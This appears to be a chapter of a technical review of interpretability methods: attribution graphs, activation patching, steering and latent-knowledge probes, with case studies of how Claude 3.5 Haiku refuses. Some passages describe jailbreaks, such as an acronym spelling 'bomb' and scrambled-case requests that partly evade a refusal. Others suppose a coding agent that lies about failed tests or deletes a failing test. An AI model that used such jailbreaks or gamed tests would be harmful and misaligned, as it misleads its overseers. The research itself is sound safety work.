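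Lindsey and colleagues found a clear case of an indirect effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* with the year 1995, which had a probability of 99%. One of the features involved responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Suppressing this feature had only a weak direct effect on the output, but it also weakened later features for the sum, and the model's top answer changed to 1997.

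### An imitation with readable parts

Indirect effects are hard to trace through an MLP block because its neurons are nonlinear, so the effect of one input depends on the others. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get round this by training a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the MLP blocks. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single block, but here each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

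a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a₁ + D_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists how active that layer's features are, and ŷ_ℓ is the imitation of the block's true output y_ℓ. The function JumpReLU sets a number to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Training minimises

L = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖d_{ℓ,i}‖ · a_{ℓ,i})

As in a sparse autoencoder, one term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the other penalises too much activity. The vector d_{ℓ,i} is all the output vectors of feature i joined together. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the activity penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty is close to a count of the active features.

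Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the research model used an average of 88 features per token, and the largest for Haiku used 235.

Models often strengthen the same concept layer after layer, so a transcoder that writes to many layers at once gives a shorter explanation. When the research model completed an analogy about capital cities, using a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven steps, all of them features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it can hide real steps. In the per-layer version, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other, which the cross-layer graph doesn't show.

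If the transcoder replaces the MLP blocks directly, its errors build up from layer to layer. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and copy its attention weights and normalisation factors into the replacement as fixed numbers. They also add back the transcoder's error in each MLP output as a constant.

The local replacement model matches the original exactly on that prompt only because it adds constants that correct the transcoders' errors. If an MLP block outputs 5 and the transcoder gives 4, the constant is 1. If a researcher then changes an earlier feature, the block might output 7 and the transcoder 4.5. The constant would still be 1, so the replacement would give 5.5 instead of 7.

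### From edges to a readable graph

With attention and normalisation fixed, every direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The graph's nodes are the active features at each token, the prompt's tokens, the transcoder's errors and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t is

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

where a_s is the source's activation and w_{s→t} is a virtual weight. This weight measures how strongly the vectors that s writes match the vector that t reads, summed over every route between them through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. Routes through other features don't count, because they appear as separate edges.

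A target's input is the sum of its incoming edges. For example, a "harmful request" feature might receive 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a feature for poison, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from one for "how to make", and −0.2 from an error node. The sum is 3, and if that exceeds the feature's threshold, the feature is active at 3. It then adds 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to the logit of "I" through a virtual weight of 0.4, and a reader can use the graph to trace that contribution back to the words of the request.

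A short prompt can still produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's inputs to add up to 1. In the example, poison supplies 59% of the harmful-request feature's input. If that feature supplies half of the logit's input, poison has an influence of about 0.29 along this route. The sum over routes of every length is

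B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A is now the matrix of rescaled edges and I the identity matrix. By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for 80% of the influence on the output. Because they ignore signs, a feature that holds an answer back counts as much as one that promotes it.

People then group related features into what the researchers call supernodes. In the main example, the research model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in a different case or context. All three promoted the same later features, so they can be treated as one for this prompt. In the grouped graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each connect to features for writing that word's first letter in the right position. These lead to a feature for writing "DAG", and other features indicate that the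 text is in the middle of an acronym.

When the researchers suppressed the group of features for "Digital" or "Analytics", the features for writing "DA" also weakened, as expected from the graph. But grouping features takes judgement, and no automatic method that Ameisen and colleagues tried could replace it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed a way to automate part of the work.

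### A refusal traced back to its causes

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method on a refusal. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed. The model writes advertisements for either substance alone, but it refused this request. Its refusals usually begin "I apologize", so the researchers traced the graph back from "I".

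Features for the words "bleach" and "ammonia" activated features for the danger of mixing them. These activated features for harmful requests, then features for refusing, and finally features for saying "I" at the start of a refusal. Features that recognise a conversation between a user and an assistant also contributed. The assistant and refusal features suppressed features for warning the user. The researchers suspect that post-training made the standard apology so strong that it suppresses a warning.

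They tested this account by suppressing one group at a time in the original model:

| Suppressed features | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| Danger of mixing bleach and ammonia | The advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful request | Something closer to a public safety notice |
| User and assistant | An immediate warning not to mix the two |

The second result is the most informative because the model still had the information that the mixture is dangerous but no longer treated the request as one to refuse. A probe that only separated dangerous requests from safe ones could have conflated the two. The third result supports the less obvious claim that the assistant features suppress the warning.

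However, the researchers suppressed the features by setting them to −2 or −3 times their original activations, rather than to zero. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that setting features to zero often isn't enough to change an output, so the graph probably captures only part of what produces the refusal.

It also covers only one prompt, so Lindsey and colleagues looked for a more general pattern by making graphs for 200 harmful prompts. They found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals. They also examined virtual weights, which don't depend on a particular prompt, and found that features for specific harms, such as blackmail and assassination, fed into the general features for harmful requests. Transcoders trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. This fits the idea that a model learns about separate kinds of harm in pretraining and that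 post-training connects them to a common refusal.

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* provides similar evidence from an open model, Gemma-2-2b-it. It studied three borderline requests that the model answers. For one, a question about testing the effect of a new bacterium, it identified a feature for infectious disease that can trigger a refusal.

### How closely the graphs match the model

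Šekrst and Geld point out that an attribution graph primarily explains the imitation. It explains the original network only if the imitation is faithful. Ameisen and colleagues measured the imitation's faithfulness in several ways on their research model, and their 2025 results are still the usual baseline.

When the replacement model recomputed attention and ran without the error corrections, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would presumably be higher.

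Two other scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, with influential nodes counting for more. The replacement score is stricter, because it counts only influence that runs through features all the way from the prompt to the output. A representative graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. With per-layer transcoders the scores were 0.78 and 0.37, so the cross-layer design mainly helps influence run through features the whole way. Pruning lowers completeness somewhat. For another acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 reduced completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

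The researchers also switched off features in the original model and compared the effects on later features with the influence that the graphs predicted. The rank correlation between the two was 0.72 over 20 prompts. Part of this agreement comes from the method, because holding attention fixed makes a direct edge almost certain to match the measured effect. Cases where one feature affects another through a third are the informative ones.

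Predictions become less reliable as the chain gets longer. One layer after a change, its effects in the local replacement model and the original model pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Errors compounded over later layers, and the size of the effects diverged more than their direction. A graph that links "bleach" to "I" through many small steps is therefore less reliable than one that links them through a few strong steps.

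Progress on these numbers since 2025 is hard to measure because later studies use other models and prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that, on its own task prompts, a replacement for the small model Qwen3-0.6B chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. Because the prompts differ, this result can't be compared with the 50% that Barez and colleagues still quoted in November 2026. A review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others from five organisations describes an attempt to improve a transcoder for GPT-2 by training it to match the model's predictions. The predictions became more similar, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705, so imitating a model's outputs better doesn't necessarily give a more complete graph.

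The choice of transcoders is now in doubt. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly beat the model's own neurons on every measure they used. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open transcoders and found that in late layers, over half of the feature activity usually came from features that closely match a single neuron. They also built a replacement model from only the most active neurons, with a small learned correction. It matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, although it was worse at reproducing the MLP outputs.

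The other transcoder features looked less like parts of the model. Most didn't reappear when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder from a different random start, and they accounted for little of how the MLP block responds to small changes in its input. A preliminary check of two cross-layer transcoders suggested the links across layers may not be faithful either. But transcoders were far better at representing specific two-word phrases, and in some comparisons their graphs had higher replacement scores. For a refusal graph, it seems sensible to check whether an important feature corresponds to a neuron or reappears in a second transcoder.

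### What the graph leaves out

Error nodes sometimes hide the part of the computation that matters. This can happen with disguised requests, which are often the ones safety researchers most want to understand. When a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled capital letters, the model refused, but Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the refusal back to the request. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, probably because such text was rare in the transcoder's training data.

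The graphs also omit inactive features, so they can't show why something didn't happen. In one jailbreak, the first letters of four words spelled "bomb", and the user asked how to make one. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the word and a general sentence about ingredients before it refused. Lindsey and colleagues' graph showed that the model didn't refuse at once because it had assembled the word letter by letter without representing a bomb. But the model still continued after writing the word, and the graphs for the next few tokens showed only copying and grammar. To find out why the refusal features had stayed inactive, the researchers had to compare these graphs with one from a direct request.

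The most serious omission is attention. The method fixes the attention weights, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the "B" in the question but didn't show how the model picked out that option.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill much of this gap. If the activations behind a head's query and key are written as sums of features, the attention score splits into one term for each pair:

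score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the activations of the features at the two positions, vᵢ and vⱼ are their vectors, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge. In the history question, the relevant heads attended to a "correct answer" feature, which was active on 1945, and they did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer.

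In a preliminary note from November 2025, Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-option questions. The model answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the user first stated a harmful purpose. Its internal "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, so the model had usually identified the answer it failed to give.

The cause was in the attention scores. Suppose a "needs an answer" feature and the "correct answer" feature together add 3 to the right option's score, while a refusal feature and a harmful-content feature together subtract 3. The attention head then no longer prefers that option. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one refusal feature appeared to have this effect, and suppressing it restored accuracy to 93%. A graph with fixed attention would have shown only a letter copied from the question. This explanation is incomplete,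 because weakening the harm feature on the right option didn't reliably restore the answer.

Explaining attention is also difficult, partly because the number of possible routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using sparse autoencoders at every layer, but this makes effects through MLP blocks nonlinear. Their method also explains a head's score for each position separately, although how much the head attends to a position depends on its scores for all positions.

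Researchers can also replace the attention blocks. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how to imitate an attention block with thousands of small heads, few of which are active at once. Their group, OpenMOSS, combined these heads with transcoders for Qwen3-1.7B in 2026. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets anyone generate the resulting attribution graphs and see which pairs of features led a head to attend to a token.

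### When the cost is worth paying

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. Several open models have ready-made transcoders, which make this training unnecessary, but someone still has to interpret the graph, which often has hundreds of nodes even after pruning. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases are the successful ones.

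A graph is most useful when a short prompt produces a surprising answer, a single token largely decides that answer, and nobody knows which intermediate steps to look for. The bleach refusal meets these conditions. Researchers who only want to test whether a known harmfulness direction affects refusals can change that direction directly, which takes much less work. They can also combine the two approaches, because a graph doesn't have to end at a token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces back from a concept that a probe detects. The same method could show what makes a harmfulness probe respond to an innocent request.

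Each graph explains only one token, so the method is poorly suited to long transcripts. If an agent deletes a failing test after hours of work, a researcher could start by tracing the first token of the delete command. But if the agent had already decided to delete the test in its written reasoning, that graph may show little more than the model following its own plan, and the researcher would need to trace the token where the plan first appeared.

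## Testing whether a representation causes the output

A probe or an attribution graph gives a researcher a hypothesis about which representation led to a refusal. To test it, the researcher changes that representation, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and checks whether the output changes. A representation is sufficient for an output if putting it in place produces the output, and necessary if the output disappears without it. Whether a representation is sufficient or necessary depends on the prompts tested and on what else the network is computing.

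### Patching an activation from another run

Activation patching takes three runs. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt that produces the behaviour, such as "How do I build a pipe bomb?" In the altered run, it reads a prompt of the same length that doesn't, such as "How do I build a pipe rack?" In the patched run, it reads the altered prompt again, but the researcher replaces one activation with its value from the clean run.

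Suppose the output is the logit of "I" (as in "I can't help") minus the logit of "Sure", and that it is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the altered run and 1.5 in the patched run. The share of the effect restored is

(patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (1.5 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.7

The patch also raises the probability of "I" from 12% to 82% when the reply starts with either word. The activation is therefore enough to produce most of the refusal.

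To test whether the representation is necessary, the researcher patches from the altered run into the clean one. The logit difference might fall only from 3 to 2, a fifth of the gap between the runs. That wouldn't contradict the first result if two attention heads both carry forward the information that the request is dangerous and either is enough for a refusal. Restoring one head would then bring the refusal back, but removing one would change little. If the refusal needs both heads, restoring one does little, but removing one ends the refusal.

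Patching can only detect what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts here are questions from a user, so patching won't detect a component that recognises a user's question, even if the refusal depends on it. The result also depends on how the prompt is altered. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compared two ways of altering factual prompts for GPT-2 XL: swapping the subject for a similar one, and adding random noise to the subject's token vectors. The peak effect of the MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise.

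A researcher can also patch a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. For a direction v of length 1, patching from run A into run B gives

h′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

### Ablating, steering and swapping

Ablation removes a component's output or, for a single direction, whatever the activation has along it:

h′ = h − (v · h) v

Zero may be an unusual value for the activation's component along that direction, so researchers often set the component to its average m instead, with h′ = h − (v · h − m) v. For a sparse autoencoder feature with activity z and dictionary vector d, the equivalent is h′ = h + (c − z) d, where c is the activity the researcher chooses and c = 0 ablates the feature. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses this form because it keeps the part of the activation that the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct. If ablating a direction ends a model's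 refusals without otherwise damaging the model, the direction was necessary for them. If the refusals continue, the model either doesn't use the direction or has another way to reach the same output.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction, usually at every token:

h′ = h + αv

Adding the direction to the activations with a positive coefficient α tests whether increasing the activation along that direction is enough to produce the behaviour. A negative α resembles ablation but can push the activation along the direction well past zero.

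Swapping exchanges the amounts of two concepts. If v and w are their directions, the researcher writes the activation as h = av + bw + r, where r is perpendicular to both, and replaces it with

h′ = bv + aw + r

Gurnee and colleagues did this kind of swap when they exchanged "spider" for "ant". A swap is a demanding test because the output must change to a particular new answer, which damage to the model would be unlikely to produce. A successful swap shows that the output depends on which of the two concepts is present, but not that either concept would be enough without the rest of the activation.

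### Estimating patches with gradients

A model with 40 layers of 32 attention heads has 1,280 heads, so patching each one at each token of a 50-token prompt takes 64,000 runs. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one clean run, one altered run and one gradient calculation:

effect ≈ g · (h_clean − h_altered)

Here g is the gradient of the logit difference in the altered run, the rate at which the logit difference changes for a very small change in the activation. The estimate assumes that this rate stays constant as the activation moves from its altered value to its clean value.

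The gradient estimate fails when the network's response to a patch is nonlinear. For example, if a later neuron passes on only the part of its input above 2, a patch that raises the input from 1 to 4 raises the output by 2. But the estimate is zero, because the gradient is zero at an input of 1. Attention causes a similar problem. If a head already gives 99.9% of its attention to one word, a small change has little effect, so the estimate is small even though a full patch might redirect the head entirely.

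In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) take the gradient halfway between the two activations. In the example this gives 3, which is too high but does detect the effect. If the network responds smoothly, the error for a whole-activation patch shrinks with the cube of the change, so halving the change cuts the error to about an eighth. However, the halfway gradient needs a separate run for each location, which removes most of the speed advantage. A sensible compromise is to shortlist components with the fast estimate, run the actual patches on those, and also patch a random sample of the low scorers to see what the estimate missed.

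### Unusual activations and backup components

An intervention can put the network in a state that no real prompt would produce, and its response is then weak evidence about how it normally works. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* found signs of this in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then describe John giving something to the other person. The correct completion is "Mary". One early attention head helps by detecting that a name has appeared twice. When the prompt was altered with noise, patching made this head look harmful to the task, and the head's usual attention pattern largely disappeared. When the prompt was altered by swapping names, which left it an ordinary sentence, the head did not look harmful. Zeroing a component and steering with a large α carry the same risk.

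Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, because later components may compensate. For example, a head might add 2 to the logit difference in favour of refusing. If a researcher removes it and a later head that had added nothing starts to add 1.5, the measured drop is only 0.5. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues that found this kind of compensation in language models. If the researcher holds the later components at their original values during the ablation, the measured drop is the full 2.

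### The subspace illusion

Patching along a single direction can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three hidden units that copies its input x to its output:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The third unit carries the number to the output. The first unit also holds the number but doesn't affect the output. The second unit is always 0, though changing it would change the output.

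The direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) leaves out the third unit. Patching along it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 adds (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1), giving (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had copied the third unit, even though that unit still holds 1. This happens because the difference in the first unit, which the output ignores, activates the second unit, which is normally dormant.

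Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with the two names. They trained a direction in the neurons of one MLP layer so that patching along it would make the model choose the wrong name. Patching along this direction reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7%, but patching all the layer's neurons at once increased it by 8%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. The weights map many directions to zero because the layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream. For a direction in the residual stream, the same removal shrank the reduction much less, from 140.7% to 127.5%.

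The illusion may also explain why researchers can change a fact in a model by editing weights where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple weight edit, so the edit can work by activating a dormant pathway.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed the method for training such directions, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that the third unit of the small network, which does carry the number, fails the same test. Part of its direction also has no direct effect on the output, and without that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. The direction in GPT-2's MLP layer changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and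 colleagues had argued that a large shift in the logits matters even when the top answer stays the same, since several components often contribute to one decision.

The reply shows that losing most of an effect in this test doesn't prove that a direction is illusory. But it doesn't explain why patching one direction in the layer had a large effect when patching the whole layer did not shift the output the same way.

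Tanyel and Ayvaz made that comparison the basis of a general check. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. Suppose the activations in two runs differ by (1, 0) and the output responds only to changes along (0, 1). Patching the whole activation then has no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between these two has an effect of 0.5, and patching along the direction perpendicular to that has an effect of −0.5. Training a direction to maximise its effect will favour the halfway direction, even if the network never uses it.

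This geometry may occur in value-related cases. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a study by Konrad and colleagues in which a probe could read the moral framing of a text from a pretrained model. The representation of the framing was nearly perpendicular to the direction that determined the model's moral verdicts, and it had no measurable effect on them. A direction trained to change the verdicts could still appear to work in that model.

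In six small models, Tanyel and Ayvaz examined 4,630 locations where patching the whole activation had no detectable effect. A direction trained in the usual way had a detectable effect at 4,300 of them. When they trained directions to match the effect of the whole patch, most of this extra effect disappeared. Difference-of-means directions, which aren't trained on the output, also had effects close to those of the whole patch, with 88% of its total effect across most tasks. The effect of a trained direction is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report the effect of patching the whole activation in the same place.

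### Controls to look for

A steering experiment should include other directions of the same length as controls. Purely random directions are a weak control because, in a large activation space, they will be nearly perpendicular to almost anything that later layers respond to. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a more realistic control in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* They shuffle the texts with and without the concept into two random groups and take the difference between the groups' mean activations. The resulting direction comes from the same activations but shouldn't represent the concept.

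Researchers should also report results at several steering strengths, because an effect that appears only when the text becomes incoherent is poor evidence of anything specific. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the best one on half of the instructions, and scored it on the other half so that a lucky choice couldn't inflate the result. With every method, stronger steering made the answers less relevant to the instruction.

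Measuring unrelated behaviours helps establish what a direction represents. If steering towards "honesty" makes a coding agent report that its tests failed, researchers should check what it reports when the tests passed. If it then reports failures that didn't happen, the direction is more closely related to reporting failure than to honesty. They should also check general ability, since a model may stop deceiving people only because it can no longer keep a false story consistent. Yang and colleagues measure fluency, knowledge, mathematics, refusals, social bias and truthfulness alongside the intended effect.

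Finally, the effect should carry over to prompts unlike those used to find the direction. When Yang and colleagues moved from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones, the intended concept often still appeared, but fluency and relevance tended to decline more, which scoring only the concept would not have shown.

### Steering compared with prompting

AxBench compared steering with prompting, the simplest way to make a model do something, for 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. A judge model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. The benchmark also measured how well each method detects concepts in text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

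| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did, but was less than half as effective at steering. A direction's accuracy as a detector is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of adding that direction to the activations.

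Bad labels explain part of the poor result for sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to users' topic tags on Stack Exchange posts and chose a separate strength for each feature. Steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, but not as well as prompting. They consider prompting hard to match because developers train these models to follow instructions, and they describe steering as controlled damage to the model.

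Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked at what a prompt does to the activations. They took replies that a model had written when prompted to be sycophantic, ran them through the model with and without that prompt, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They therefore trained a steering method whose strength depends on the activation at each token:

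h′ = h + α · ReLU(w · h + b) · v

This compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on tests of personas.

A broader comparison by Yang and colleagues, which tested 23 methods, including this one, on 15 measures, was less favourable. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting in either of their two models without also causing more side effects. The version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method that acts on all layers improved concept expression in the larger model by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, but scores on the normalised side-effect measures fell by an average of 0.12. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that steering can match or beat prompting for the broadest descriptions of a behaviour, but falls well behind for more specific ones.

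These benchmarks mainly measure how useful steering is for controlling a model. A direction can be part of the model's normal computation and still steer badly, for example because the behaviour also depends on other representations that the researcher hasn't changed.

### Why successful steering doesn't prove normal use

Steering shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but not that it does so when nobody intervenes. The added vector may activate a dormant pathway, or it may directly raise the scores of suitable words without affecting the process that normally selects them. Heyman and Vandeputte found that even when a prompt and a constant steering vector both make a model sycophantic, they change its activations in different ways.

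The size of the intervention helps to show whether a direction that can cause refusals also explains the model's ordinary ones. Suppose the model's activations along a direction average 6 on harmful requests and 2 on harmless ones. If the model refuses harmless requests only after a researcher adds 30, the natural difference of 4 is too small to explain its ordinary refusals in the same way. The evidence would be much stronger if adding 4 made the model refuse harmless requests and subtracting 4 made it answer harmful ones, while random directions of the same size did neither. It would be stronger still if the direction's value also predicted which borderline requests the model refuses without intervention.

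## Finding out whether a model knows more than it says

To tell whether a coding agent lied about a failed test or misread the log, researchers need to recover its latent knowledge, the information that a model holds internally and can use but does not state in its output. They look for a method that accurately reads what the model takes to be true, even when its output is false. Here, a model takes a claim to be true if it represents the claim as true in a form it can use, whether or not it has beliefs as a person does.

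The obvious method is to train a probe on statements that people have labelled true or false. But people can only label statements they can check, and the probe would be most useful for those they can't. The probe might also learn to identify what people believe is true, even when they are mistaken. These problems made a method that needs no labels attractive.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method called contrast-consistent search in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It relies on the logical rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

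The method starts with yes-or-no questions. For each question, researchers write two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activation at the end of each. A probe could easily learn to detect the final word, so the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. A linear probe then turns the two activations into p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that the "Yes" text and the "No" text are true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

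[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probability of 0.5 for every text would meet this condition, so the second term measures confidence and is small only if at least one of the probabilities is close to zero.

Suppose a probe gives the "Yes" text about cats 0.9 and the "No" text 0.2. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total loss of 0.05. The loss would be 0.25 if the probe gave both texts 0.5, and 1.45 if it gave both 0.9. The average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is 0.85, so the probe's answer is "Yes".

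A probe that gave the "Yes" text 0.2 and the "No" text 0.9 would also have a loss of 0.05, so we can't tell from the loss which end of the direction stands for truth. Burns and colleagues describe a way to decide which end it is without labels, but in their tests they used whichever interpretation was more accurate.

Across five models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for favouring one option, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In a test closer to the method's purpose, the researchers began the prompt with wrongly answered questions to encourage the model to give wrong answers too. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's accuracy on UnifiedQA didn't fall (82.1% before and 83.8% after), so it had apparently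 found something that the misleading examples didn't change.

### What else satisfies the loss

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out knowledge. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, with h = 1 for yes and h = 0 for no. Suppose a probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

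consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

This probe has the lowest possible loss, yet its "answer" to every question is whether the question mentions an animal. A second theorem covers probes that give intermediate probabilities. It uses a slightly corrected version of the loss and shows that, for any probe and any other way of sorting the questions, there is a probe with the same loss that sorts them that way. This is because swapping the two probabilities, such as 0.9 and 0.2 in the example about cats, reverses the answer without changing the loss, and a probe could make that swap for any selection of questions.

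The theorems don't establish that a linear probe could compute such a property, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using film reviews that the probe should have sorted into positive and negative. They added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

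The next experiment used a distraction more common in real datasets than the word "banana": someone's opinion. Each prompt stated what an expert called Alice thought of the review, and the researchers assigned her opinion at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. With an instruction-tuned model, the result was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes might instead have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the text.

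That explanation doesn't fit a third experiment, in which the prompt never stated Alice's answer. The worked examples in the prompt showed her classifying texts correctly, except for those about companies, which she always classified wrongly because she disliked capitalism. When the next text was about a company, almost half of the probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. Simpler unsupervised methods mostly still gave the right one.

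One of those simpler methods was principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most, without any logical constraint. It agreed with contrast-consistent search more often than their separate accuracies would predict. Much of the success of contrast-consistent search therefore seems to come from the paired texts, which make truth a prominent difference, and little from the consistency condition. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the texts, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent difference need not reflect knowledge.

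Adding more logical conditions may not help. A model can predict internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of those sets of beliefs can be roughly as consistent as the model's own knowledge.

### Truth directions and how far they transfer

Most later work went back to using labels, because labels specify which feature a probe should find. Marks and Tegmark found their truth directions using labelled statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". Such a direction can reveal latent knowledge only if it still works on statements unlike those in its training set.

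Studies usually measure a probe's performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. A score of 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

Negation is a simple test of a probe, because "Paris is not in Australia" requires the same knowledge as a positive statement about Paris. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on positive statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, worked on four in Llama-3.1-8B and five in Llama-3.1-70B, and worked on all six in the instruction-trained version of the 70B model. The researchers conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, but they set a low standard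 by counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. They also tested probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. These scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 in the trained model, so the probes weren't creating the truth direction themselves.

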